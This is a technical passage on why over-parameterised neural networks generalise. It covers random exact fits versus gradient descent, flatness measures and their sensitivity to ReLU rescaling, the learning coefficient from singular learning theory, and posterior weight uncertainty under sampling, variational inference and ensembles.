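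Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also tested the idea by drawing random weights until a network happened to fit 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7 exactly. These random fits had a test accuracy of about 83%. SGD did no better when it started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, but it reached 96.3% from a standard initialisation with smaller weights. Rescaling a layer does not change a ReLU network's classifications, so the random fits were equally accurate at every scale. Widening the network improved the accuracy of SGD but not of the random fits.

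In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that there is a gap in matrix factorisation between how well gradient descent and random exact fits generalise. For several activation functions, random exact fits become no better than chance as width grows, in settings where earlier work shows that gradient descent generalises well. With linear activation and normalised weights, random exact fits approach perfect generalisation as depth grows.

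The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement, since Mingard and colleagues used far more images than Peleg and Hein. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated the accuracy of typical exact fits for networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. With 30 MNIST images, typical accuracy for their base network was 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three architectures on both datasets. However, binary weights differ from ordinary ones, and the 13.5-point gap with 600 images is still large.

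All these experiments compare predictions, and agreement in predictions does not imply agreement in the weights. The two-weight network is small enough to compare both. With initial weights drawn from a standard Gaussian, gradient flow fits the observation from only three-eighths of the starts. In the rest, the neuron becomes or stays inactive. The successful runs all compute the same function as the exact fits in the posterior for the same prior, but the weights are distributed differently. One weight is more than twice as large as the other in 29% of the successful runs, compared with a probability of 44% under the exact posterior.

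## Measuring flatness at the solution

One can choose between exact fits by the shape of the loss around them, instead of relying on a prior or an optimiser. The loss rises slowly around a flat minimum and quickly around a sharp one. Many researchers expect networks at flat minima to predict better on new data. However, rescaling a ReLU neuron changes most measures of flatness without changing the network's function.

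### Two arguments for flat minima

The older argument concerns description length. Suppose we store a weight with a rounding error of at most δ. If the loss has second derivative h in that weight, rounding raises the loss by at most about ½hδ². This rise stays within a tolerance ε if δ is at most √(2ε/h), so the weight needs ½·log₂h bits plus a constant. A weight with a quarter of the curvature needs one bit fewer. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made a similar argument in 1997, based on the minimum description length principle that a model which describes its data compactly has probably captured regularities rather than noise.

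The Bayesian evidence leads to a similar preference. For a single weight with a narrow peak at w*, the integral over the weight is roughly the height of the peak times its width:

p(D) ≈ p(D | w*)·p(w*)·√(2π/h),

where h is now the second derivative of the negative log-likelihood. If two exact fits have the same prior density, one with curvature 1 contributes ten times as much to the evidence as one with curvature 100. With many weights, the widths multiply. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that a minimum that is twice as flat along each of N weights occupies 2ᴺ times the volume.

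### The usual measures and the rescaling objection

Most measures of flatness use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. One is its largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction, and another is its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. A third measure, ε-sharpness, is the largest rise in the loss within a distance ε of the minimum. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, divide this rise by one plus the loss at the minimum. If that loss is zero and ε is small, the result is about ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue.

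The two-weight network has the loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)² when its neuron is active. At an exact fit, the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²) and eigenvalues w₁² + w₂² and 0. Its trace is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Within a distance of 0.1, the loss rises by at most about 0.01 around the first point and 0.50 around the second. The network computes max(0, x) at both points, so its predictions are the same despite the difference in flatness.

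Dinh and his co-authors prove that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian is not zero. The argument extends to deeper networks.

Measuring the volume of the low-loss region does not solve the problem. In the two-weight network, the loss is below 0.005 where w₁w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. The part of this strip between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10 has area 0.2·ln 10 ≈ 0.46. Each further factor of ten in w₁ adds the same area, so the total is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of such a network has infinite volume in this sense, provided neither weight matrix is zero, so these minima are all equally flat by this measure. Weighting the volume by a proper prior makes it finite, but the comparison then depends on the prior.

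### The flattest fit and the smallest fit

On the curve of exact fits in the two-weight network, the Hessian trace equals the sum of squared weights. The flattest exact fit is therefore also the minimum-norm solution, (1, 1).

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, favours the same weights here. It minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Each step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. At an exact fit of the two-weight network, the worst-case loss is about ½ρ²(w₁² + w₂²), which equals a weight decay penalty with λ = ρ².

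Flatness and minimum norm do not always favour the same solution. In the one-observation regression, the Hessian is the same at every point, with trace 5. The minimum-norm solution (1, 2) is therefore no flatter than (5, 0) or (−3, 4), although the three predict different outputs for other inputs.

In some networks, minimising the norm and minimising the Hessian trace select different solutions. For example, suppose the single neuron a·max(0, u·x) has to output 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 2). An exact fit needs a·u = (1, 0.5), so only the scale a is free. The sum of squared weights is a² + 1.25/a², which is smallest at a ≈ 1.06, while the Hessian trace is 5a² + 2/a², which is smallest at a ≈ 0.80. Unlike the norm, the trace depends on the size of the inputs.

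### Measures that withstand rescaling

Several later measures combine the curvature with the size of the weights, so that the effects of rescaling cancel. Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this for one layer. If the layer has a single output, the measure is the sum of its squared weights multiplied by the trace of the loss Hessian with respect to those weights. For the output weight of the two-weight network, this equals w₂²·w₁² = 1 at every exact fit.

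The cancellation works only if all neurons in the layer have the same scaling factor. Suppose a network has two parallel neurons with all weights equal to 1, and its target output at x = 1 is 2. The relative flatness of the output layer is 2 × 2 = 4. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight changes this to 1.25 × 5 = 6.25, although the function is the same.

Rescaling individual neurons does not change the Fisher–Rao norm, √(wᵀGw). Here G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the predicted distribution. For Gaussian noise with variance 1, G is JᵀJ averaged over the inputs, so the norm is the root mean square of Jw. In the two-weight network, Jw = 2w₁w₂ = 2 at every exact fit.

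In a ReLU network without biases, Jw is the number of layers times the output, so the Fisher–Rao norm depends only on the depth and the training outputs. The drawback of this invariance is that the norm is the same for any two exact fits of the same architecture, even if their outputs differ at every other input. In the regression, it equals 5 along the whole line.

Other researchers use Riemannian geometry, in which a metric defines the length of a small step at each point. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) report in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* that Kristiadi and colleagues (2023) concluded that flatness does not depend on the coordinates if one states the metric and converts it along with the weights.

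That result does not by itself answer the objection about rescaling, because rescaling moves to a different point rather than describing the same point in new coordinates. If we use Euclidean distance as the metric and convert it correctly between coordinates, the trace is still 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1) in any coordinate system. The two values agree only if rescaling preserves the metric, as it does for the Fisher information matrix.

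Ahmed and co-authors use this metric to define sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H. They prove that smooth maps that preserve the function also preserve this trace. The proof requires G to be invertible, but *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that G is singular for feedforward ReLU networks at all non-trivial weights. In the two-weight network, the determinant of G at an exact fit is w₁²w₂² − 1 = 0.

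A pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the null space, avoids the division by zero. But with squared error and unit noise variance, H equals G at every exact fit, so the trace becomes the rank of the Jacobian, which is 1 at every exact fit of both running examples. The trace is then the number of directions that the data determine, and no longer describes how steeply the loss rises along them.

In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal entries of both matrices and add a small constant to those of G. They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant. With a constant of 0.01, the estimate would be 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1).

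| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | Rescalings it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace or largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | None |
| Largest loss rise within 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | None |
| Relative flatness of the output layer | 1 | 1 | One factor for the whole layer |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 2 | 2 | A separate factor for each neuron |
| Trace of G⁻¹H, with a pseudo-inverse | 1 | 1 | A separate factor for each neuron |
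| Its diagonal estimate, constant 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.50 | None exactly |

### Early evidence on generalisation

A measure that depends on scaling could still be useful if training tends to produce weights of similar scale. Keskar and colleagues reported in 2017 that SGD with large batches tends to reach sharp minima, while small batches lead to flatter ones that generalise better. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a larger comparison from 2019, in which Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 complexity measures and found that sharpness measures predicted generalisation best. SAM then improved accuracy on many image tasks, which seemed to confirm that flatness causes better generalisation.

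Fan and colleagues found a similar correlation when they varied the batch size, but the opposite one when they varied the amount of data. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and evaluated them all using the loss on a small subset. To estimate the volume around each solution, they moved the weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far the weights could move before the loss exceeded 0.1. The networks trained on more data also fitted the small subset and generalised much better, but their volumes were smaller. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.

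Among the weight settings that Fan and colleagues found to fit the small subset, the flattest did not generalise best. They suggest that most of the many sharp minima generalise badly, but a few generalise very well. Adding training images with wrong labels also led to small volumes, but with poor test accuracy. Flatness may therefore help to avoid sharp minima that generalise badly, but it does not identify the few that generalise well.

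### A comparison with matched seeds

The most direct test comes from Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained ResNet, VGG and vision transformer (ViT) image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For each of ten seeds, they used the same initial weights and the same order of examples under six training conditions. The baseline had no regularisation. The others used SAM, weight decay, data augmentation (random rotations and crops), or SAM together with one of the other two. Ten runs of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 gave these averages, where higher values of both measures mean sharper minima:

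| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest network had the lowest accuracy and the sharpest had the highest. SAM increased both sharpness measures in all three pairs, although it is designed to find flat minima. Mason-Williams and colleagues explain that SAM makes the loss robust within a small neighbourhood, which does not guarantee low values of these measures. They report the same overall pattern for VGG and ViT.

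There were exceptions. On CIFAR-100, weight decay alone made ResNet18 sharper but lowered its accuracy from 53.0% to 52.1%. On TinyImageNet, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm. Sharper networks were not always more accurate when SAM's radius was varied on CIFAR-10, either. A radius of 0.25 gave the highest accuracy, 83.5%, while 0.5 gave a sharper network with an accuracy of only 62.9%.

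The increase in sharpness may partly reflect less confident predictions. For a two-class problem with the logistic loss, the second derivative with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.09 for p = 0.9 but only about 0.0001 for p = 0.9999. The baseline had a training loss of about 0.0001, so it assigned probabilities close to 1, which makes the loss flat. The networks trained with augmentation misclassified about 1% of the training images, and those trained with augmentation and SAM about 2%. The comparison shows that a low value of these measures does not guarantee good generalisation. It does not show that the sharper of two exact fits with the same training loss is better, because the networks compared are not such fits.

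In a smaller experiment, the same team trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. The minima became sharper under both measures, although training and test accuracy stayed at 100%. Sharpness in this case reflects the narrow gap between the classes, not memorisation.

Combining groups of runs can also reverse a trend. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that some learning rates and batch sizes produced flatter networks overall, but regularisation still increased sharpness within each matched set of runs. A correlation across all runs may therefore reflect the training settings rather than the effect of flatness.

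### Exactly flat directions and the Laplace approximation

Flatness also causes a more basic problem for Bayesian formulas. With d weights, the Laplace approximation (the Gaussian approximation to the posterior that we met earlier) estimates the evidence as

p(D) ≈ p(D | w*)·p(w*)·(2π)^(d/2) / √(det H),

where H is the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood. In the two-weight network, one eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the determinant is zero and the estimate is infinite. The true evidence is finite. The approximation fails because it treats the curve of exact fits as an infinitely long straight line along which the prior density never falls. Including the prior in the Hessian makes the estimate finite, but the width along the flat direction then depends on the prior.

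The same problem affects the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common formula for comparing models. In a model whose parameters are all identifiable, the posterior's width in each direction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. Each direction therefore multiplies the evidence by a factor proportional to 1/√n, and d directions add (d/2)·log n to the negative log evidence. The BIC uses this term as its complexity penalty.

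More data do not narrow the posterior along an exactly flat direction, so that direction should add nothing to the BIC penalty. The penalty for two parameters and a million observations is 13.8, but the data constrain only one direction in the two-weight network, and that direction adds 6.9. Murfet and colleagues point out that the BIC penalty for large networks is so high that one would almost never choose them. They add that this conclusion rests on a mathematical error, because the derivation of BIC assumes an identifiable model.

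### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient κ, which most papers write as λ. Let K(w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true data distribution to the one that the weights w predict. It is zero if the two are equal. As ε shrinks, the volume of weights near the true ones with K(w) below ε is proportional to ε^κ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε).

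Take the two-weight network with true slope 1, inputs x = 1 and noise variance 1. Then K(w) = ½(1 − w₁w₂)² when w₁ is positive, so K is below ε in a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Between w₁ = ½ and w₁ = 2, the area of the strip is

2·√(2ε)·ln 4.

The area is 0.277 for ε = 0.005 and 0.0277 for an ε 100 times smaller. It is proportional to ε^(1/2), so κ = 1/2. If both weights were identifiable, the region would be an ellipse whose area shrinks in proportion to ε, and κ would be 2/2 = 1.

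More generally, if the Jacobian has the same rank r at all nearby settings, κ is r/2. Rescaling does not change κ, so it is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the local version of κ unchanged.

At special points, κ contains more information than the rank. For the earlier model with output w³ and target 0, the rank wrongly suggested a free direction. Since K(w) = w⁶/2, the interval where K is below ε has length proportional to ε^(1/6). This gives κ = 1/6, which means the data determine the weight, but only weakly.

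The coefficient also depends on the true function. If the true slope of the two-weight network were 0, every setting with a negative w₁ would fit the true function exactly. The volume around such a setting would not shrink, so κ would be 0. Murfet and colleagues confirmed that κ rises with the complexity of the true function in experiments with small ReLU networks and networks with a smooth activation function.

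This also shows that the argument equating flatness with large volume leaves out the number of constrained directions, which matters more than their curvature when the tolerance is small enough. Suppose one minimum has K = 10,000u² and does not depend on a second weight v, which can vary over an interval of length 1. Another has K = u² + v². The first is 5,000 times sharper by Hessian trace. The region where K is below a tolerance ε has area 0.02·√ε for the first and πε for the second, so the sharper minimum has the larger volume once ε is below about 0.00004.

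Murfet and colleagues cite Watanabe's result that averaging predictions over the posterior gives an expected error of about κ/n, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Using only the MAP estimate of the weights gives an expected error of about C/n, where C is generally larger than κ. In an identifiable model, both constants are d/2, so the two errors are equal to leading order.

### Estimates in large models

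Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use κ to repair the description-length argument. They prove that some code for n observations is longer than a code based on the true distribution by κ·log n, to leading order. Curvature affects only smaller terms. A model with a low κ should therefore tolerate coarser rounding of its weights.

Nobody can compute κ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Lau and colleagues introduced the standard method in an earlier paper. It draws weights near the trained setting w* from a density proportional to

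exp(−t·L(w) − (g/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the average loss, t sets the importance of the loss, and g keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate is t times the average rise in the loss. If the loss is quadratic with curvature μ in some direction, that direction contributes

½·tμ/(tμ + g).

This approaches ½ for large t, and a flat direction contributes 0. The sum over all directions is half of MacKay's number of well-determined parameters, with g in place of the prior's precision.

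For finite t, the estimate is not invariant, even though κ is. Urdshals and colleagues set t = 30 and g = 300 for their language models. With these values, the formula gives 0.08 for the two-weight network at (1, 1) and 0.45 at (10, 0.1), while the true κ is ½ at both points.

They applied the method to Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of several checkpoints (saved stages of training), they also found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in the loss below 0.5. Over large parts of training, this number grew linearly with the estimated κ, with R² values of at least 0.98. But both quantities tend to rise during training, so a common trend could explain part of the fit.

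The estimates were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic. The method is accurate for deep linear networks, for which a theorem by Aoyagi gives the exact coefficients. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses such exact values to compare samplers. No exact values are available for large transformers, so Urdshals and colleagues compare checkpoints only within a single model and with fixed settings.

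Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the standard sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When g was large enough to prevent this, the estimate depended on little except g. They instead changed one attention head or feedforward block at a time and used only samples that preserved the predictions. They did this for all 144 such components at 154 checkpoints.

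Within this region, the curvature almost completely determined the estimate, and higher-order terms typically changed it by about 0.03%. Increasing t/g from 10⁴ to 10⁶ multiplied the estimate by about 16, because the curvatures range continuously from large to tiny, with no gap between constrained and free directions. For a real network, the number of effective parameters therefore depends on how small a change in the loss one counts.

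The ranking of the components may be more useful than the absolute values. Ji and colleagues compared the estimates with the effect of removing each component from the final model. The rank correlation was 0.64 on an artificial bracket-matching task, but 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

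## Estimating the uncertainty that remains in the weights

A MAP estimate, the smallest exact fit and the flattest exact fit are all single points, so none of them shows how far the weights could move without contradicting the data. The posterior shows this, but in an over-parameterised network much of its spread comes directly from the prior.

### The spread in the two examples

In the one-observation regression with prior variance 1 and noise variance 1, the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate (0.83, 1.67). Its precision (the inverse of its variance) in any direction is the prior's precision plus the precision the data add. The observation adds 5 in the direction (1, 2) and nothing in the direction (−2, 1). The posterior variance is therefore 1/6 along (1, 2) and remains at the prior value of 1 along (−2, 1). A thousand repeats of the observation would reduce the first variance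 to 0.0002 and leave the second at 1.

The posterior variance of w₁ combines the variances along the two directions and equals 5/6, which gives a 95% interval from −0.96 to 2.62. This interval depends heavily on the prior. With a prior variance of 100, the same data give an interval from −16.5 to 18.5. Even with the unit prior, the data reduce the variance of w₁ by only 17% from its prior value, compared with 67% for w₂. These two reductions add up to 0.83, which is MacKay's number of well-determined parameters for λ = 1.

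For a network, the Laplace approximation usually leaves out the second derivatives of the outputs, so the precision matrix is

JᵀJ/σ² + I/τ².

If v is in the null space of J, the first term is zero along v, so the variance in that direction is τ² whatever the data are. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) calls this "prior conformity". The approximation requires that the network fits well and that its outputs are nearly linear in the weights around the estimate.

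The outputs of the two-weight network are not linear in its weights, so the formula is only approximate. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, so that λ = 0.1, the MAP estimate is (0.949, 0.949) and the free direction is (1, −1). The formula gives a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, but a straight step of that length changes the output from 0.9 to 0.4. The posterior instead follows the curve of constant output. The sum of squared weights rises faster along this curve than along a straight line, so the exact Hessian gives a smaller variance of 0.5. If we add a spare neuron, the posterior density is constant along the arc of splits, and the exact Hessian gives an infinite variance along it, while the formula still gives 1.

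### What long sampling runs found

A sampler avoids these approximations. Each run, called a chain, moves randomly through weight space so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Kobialka and colleagues drew 10 million samples from 10,000 chains for a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, using the airfoil data set (1,503 examples with five inputs each). They also ran 8,000 chains on a classification task and 1,000 on images of clothing.

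In the middle layers, the distribution of a single weight closely matched its Gaussian prior. Weights in the first and last layers often had several peaks or much narrower distributions. In a small, under-parameterised network, the symmetries left distinct patterns instead.

Part of this follows from a theorem about balance. For a ReLU network without biases, in which every weight has prior variance τ², Kobialka and colleagues prove that

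E‖W‖² − τ² × (number of weights in W)

has the same value for every layer's weight matrix W. The MAP estimate balances each neuron exactly, while the posterior balances the layers only on average. Suppose that the data raise a layer's expected sum of squares by 8τ² above its value under the prior. They must then do so in every layer. This is an increase of 3% in a layer with 16 × 16 weights, but 50% in an output layer with 16. So the middle layers of such a network should look most like the prior. Kobialka and colleagues emphasise another reason, which is that biases disturb the balance where data enter and leave the network.

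A prior-like distribution for every weight does not mean that the network has ignored the data. Consider a linear network with M hidden neurons,

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_M·v_M)·x,

and suppose that the data have fixed the slope at 1. Kobialka and colleagues show that, as M grows, each weight's variance approaches the prior variance and the covariance between uₘ and vₘ is 1/M. With 100 neurons and a unit prior, that correlation is about 0.01. Any two of the products uₘvₘ have a correlation of −1/99. These correlations are almost invisible one by one, yet the slope has a standard deviation of 10 under the prior and 0 under the posterior.

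The same holds in the sampled networks. On the airfoil data, the covariance matrix of the weights had an intricate structure, and the networks showed no sign of ignoring the data. An analysis that keeps only the mean and variance of each weight discards the covariances between weights, and with them what the network has learned.

### How redundant neurons share the work

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, asks what remains uncertain once the function is known. The network has p inputs, no biases, and one hidden layer with more ReLU neurons than the function needs. The splitting construction can replace one necessary neuron with k copies, each supplying a proportion of its contribution, where the proportions c₁, …, c_k add up to 1. The function and the prior density are the same for all proportions, so neither determines the split.

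The proportions nevertheless have a definite distribution, because some splits have more room around them in weight space than others. Kobialka and colleagues derived it, and Rügamer builds on it to find the mean and covariance of the weights. The density is proportional to

(c₁·c₂·…·c_k)^(α − 1), where α = (p + 1)/2.

This is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. Here p + 1 is the number of weights a neuron has, p incoming and one outgoing. With five inputs, α is 3, and the probability that one of two copies has a share above 80% is 12%. With 100 inputs, the standard deviation of a copy's share falls from 0.19 to 0.05, so the split is nearly always close to even.

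The theorem holds for a fixed assignment of copies to necessary neurons and conditions on weights very close to the minimum-norm solutions. These solutions have zero volume, so the answer depends on what "very close" means. On the set of solutions itself, Kobialka and colleagues obtain α = ½, which changes the 12% to 59%. The derivation gets (p + 1)/2 by letting every copy deviate from the necessary neuron's direction by the same angle, which gives a copy of length r room proportional to rᵖ. Both papers describe the neighbourhood as a tube of constant width, but such a tube would give ½ again. The value (p + 1)/2 also describes how k neurons drawn independently from the prior divide their total squared length, so it is another form of prior conformity.

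Rügamer tested the theory on data from a network with five neurons and five inputs. The fitted networks had 5, 10, 20 or 40 neurons and used between 64 and 16,384 training examples. Each chain started from a trained network. The measured shares closely followed the predicted distribution for groups of 2 to 14 copies. This is weaker support than it seems, because the formula for measuring the shares is inexact and would turn true shares of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.67 and 0.33. The average length of a copy, which Rügamer measured directly, also matched the theory. But for two copies, the predicted average is 0.69 of the original length for α = 3 and 0.64 for α = ½, so this test hardly distinguishes between the two values of α.

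The main claim does not depend on α. With five neurons, none of them redundant, the uncertainty in the predictions vanished as the data grew, while the total variance of the weights across chains stayed constant. Different chains had settled on different orderings of the neurons. Rügamer reports that the variance within a single ordering also vanished. However, a Gaussian prior of fixed width should leave some spread within an ordering because of rescaling, as it does in the two-weight network.

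### Judging a sampler by its predictions

The usual way to check a sampler is to run several chains and compute R̂, which compares the variance between chains with the variance within them. A value near 1 means that the chains agree. When computed on raw weights, R̂ can stay high however long the chains run, because each chain may order the neurons differently.

Rügamer argues that a chain that takes small enough steps almost never changes the ordering of its neurons, because it would have to pass through a point where two neurons are interchangeable, and such points have zero volume. The experiments used a sampler with larger jumps than the argument allows, but the expected number of changes per chain was still below one. Staying in one ordering does not harm predictions. In a network with 40 neurons, the uncertainty measured from predictions fell steadily between 64 and 16,384 examples,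 but the uncertainty measured in the weights hardly changed, so a stopping rule based on the weights would never have taken effect.

We should therefore compute R̂ on the network's outputs at the inputs where we need predictions, because chains can agree on the training data long before they agree on other inputs. For example, we could sample the regression's posterior with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. In the limit of small steps, the effect of the starting point decays at rate 6 along (1, 2) but only at rate 1 along (−2, 1). Predictions at the training input therefore converge six times faster than predictions at (−2, 1).

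Predicting well takes far fewer chains than mapping the posterior. Kobialka and colleagues found that the quality of the averaged predictions improved only slowly after about 10 to 20 chains, though it kept improving up to 10,000.

### Averaging predictions instead of weights

The posterior mean can be a meaningless summary of a network's weights, because weight settings that compute the same function can average to one that computes a different function. For example, two ReLU neurons with outgoing weights of 1 can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Their incoming weights can be either (1, −1) or, with the neurons swapped, (−1, 1). The average of these two settings has incoming weights (0, 0), so it computes zero everywhere.

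In a tanh network with a symmetric prior, flipping the signs of all weights into and out of a hidden neuron changes neither the likelihood nor the prior. Those weights therefore have posterior mean zero, even when the data determine the function well. The safe procedure is to run each sampled network on the input and average the outputs. A summary of the weights requires either a single chain that has kept one ordering of the neurons or samples whose neurons have been matched across networks.

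### How variational approximations fail

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It takes a simple family of distributions, most often an independent Gaussian for each weight (the mean-field approximation), and finds the member closest to the posterior. It does this by maximising the expected log-likelihood of the data minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the approximating distribution from the prior.

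A mean-field approximation with independent Gaussians cannot represent correlations between the weights. For the regression, the best such approximation has the correct mean, but its variances for the two weights are 0.5 and 0.2 instead of 0.83 and 0.33. It underestimates the uncertainty along the free direction (−2, 1), which the data leave undetermined, giving a variance of 0.44 instead of 1. It also overestimates the uncertainty along (1, 2), which the data do determine, giving 0.26 instead of 0.17.

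The problem grows with the number of redundant weights. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, studied a linear model whose output is the average of K weights, with a single observation. They widened the prior with K to keep the output's prior variance constant. If this variance and the noise variance are both 1, the exact posterior variance of the output is ½, but the mean-field approximation gives K/(K + 1), which approaches the prior variance of 1 as K grows. Kurle and colleagues attribute this to an extra penalty in the mean-field objective, compared with the objective for an approximation that covers all the equivalent weights. The penalty disappears only if the mean-field approximation returns to the prior.

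In wide networks, the predictions themselves can return to the prior. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved this for networks of any depth with Gaussian noise and activation functions such as tanh. The best mean-field approximation's divergence from the prior stays below a bound that does not depend on width, and the most that a bounded divergence can shift the mean prediction shrinks like one over the square root of the width. In an experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, networks wider than about 1,000 neurons had a mean prediction within roughly 0.01 of the prior's. The bounds are too loose to be very informative for networks of ordinary width. The theorem does not cover ReLU, but the paper gives an example of a ReLU network that also underfits.

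Reorderings cause a different failure, in which a single Gaussian settles between equivalent peaks. Settling on one of them would be harmless. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, fitted one Gaussian to two equal peaks with standard deviation 1, starting the fit at one of them. When the peaks were less than about 5 apart, the fitted Gaussian moved to the midpoint. For equivalent weights, the midpoint can give a much worse function, as with |x| above. They also show that equivalent peaks lie close together in wide networks with one hidden layer. They propose averaging the approximation over all reorderings, and they estimate the new objective without summing over every permutation. The averaging provably improves the fit but does not deal with rescaling.

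### What an ensemble covers

The simplest alternative is a deep ensemble of networks trained from different random initialisations, usually with weight decay. Each member is roughly a MAP estimate, or at least a local optimum. The members can usefully differ in the function they compute. They can also differ in the order of their neurons, which does not affect predictions.

An ensemble does not capture the posterior spread around each optimum. The regression has only one MAP estimate, so fully trained members all end at (0.83, 1.67) and show no uncertainty, although the posterior variance along (−2, 1) is 1. If training stops before weight decay has removed the effect of the starting weights, the members differ in that direction, but the amount depends on the initialisation and the stopping time. The share of members that reach an optimum also need not match its posterior probability.

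Kobialka and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network of 76,106 parameters. A higher log predictive density means the model assigned more probability to the correct labels.

| Method | Accuracy | Log predictive density | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 78.5% | −1.67 | 12.9 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 71.3% | −0.84 | 15.8 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 82.2% | −0.53 | 11.6 |
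| 10 sampling chains | 82.7% | −0.51 | 14.4 |

Sampling added little to the ensemble here, but on the airfoil data, 10 chains had about half the prediction error of an ensemble of 125 networks for the same computing time (0.142 against 0.287). In Rügamer's results with 64 examples, sampling lowered the error from 0.281 to 0.220 with 5 neurons but raised it from 0.258 to 0.299 with 40 neurons. With 2,048 examples and 40 neurons, both methods reached 0.204. An ensemble is therefore a reasonable default for predictions, but its spread is not a posterior variance for the weights.

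### Real uncertainty or redundant description?

One can object that much of this weight uncertainty reflects only how the function is described. If we describe a function by its merged neurons in a fixed order, the orderings and split proportions disappear, and no prediction changes. Rügamer proposes to count the total variance of the weights as part of a model's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. But that total also depends on the description. In a deep linear network with d weights and prior variance τ², Rügamer puts it at dτ² even when the slope is known exactly. Adding weights that the function does not need therefore raises the total, even though we know no less about the function.

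Other free directions do reflect ignorance. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, looked for weights that explain the training data equally well without being symmetric copies of each other. They restricted the inner weights to 200,000 randomly drawn settings and gave the output weights a Gaussian prior, which let them compute the predictive distribution exactly, as a mixture with one Gaussian per setting. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the settings contributed to the mixture, and their predictions differed. With more inputs and about as many neurons as training examples, often only one setting mattered.

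Random draws might miss the best weight settings, so Fisher and Marzouk also constructed 1,000 settings that should all fit the data equally well. These also gave distinct predictions, and the predictive uncertainty did not shrink when the numbers of inputs, neurons and examples grew in proportion. That result depends on a prior that allows only the constructed settings. A continuous prior might fill the gaps between the separate predictions, but they point out that an approximation around a single setting would still be overconfident.

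The Jacobian J can show whether the remaining freedom in the weights affects the network's predictions or only how its function is parameterised. For a weight direction v that leaves the training outputs unchanged, we can recompute Jv on the inputs where the network will be used. If Jv is nonzero for any of these inputs, the training data do not determine the network's output there. If it is zero for every input, a small step along v changes the weights but, to first order, not the function. The Jacobian is only reliable for small steps, so for long ones we should compare the outputs of sampled networks instead.

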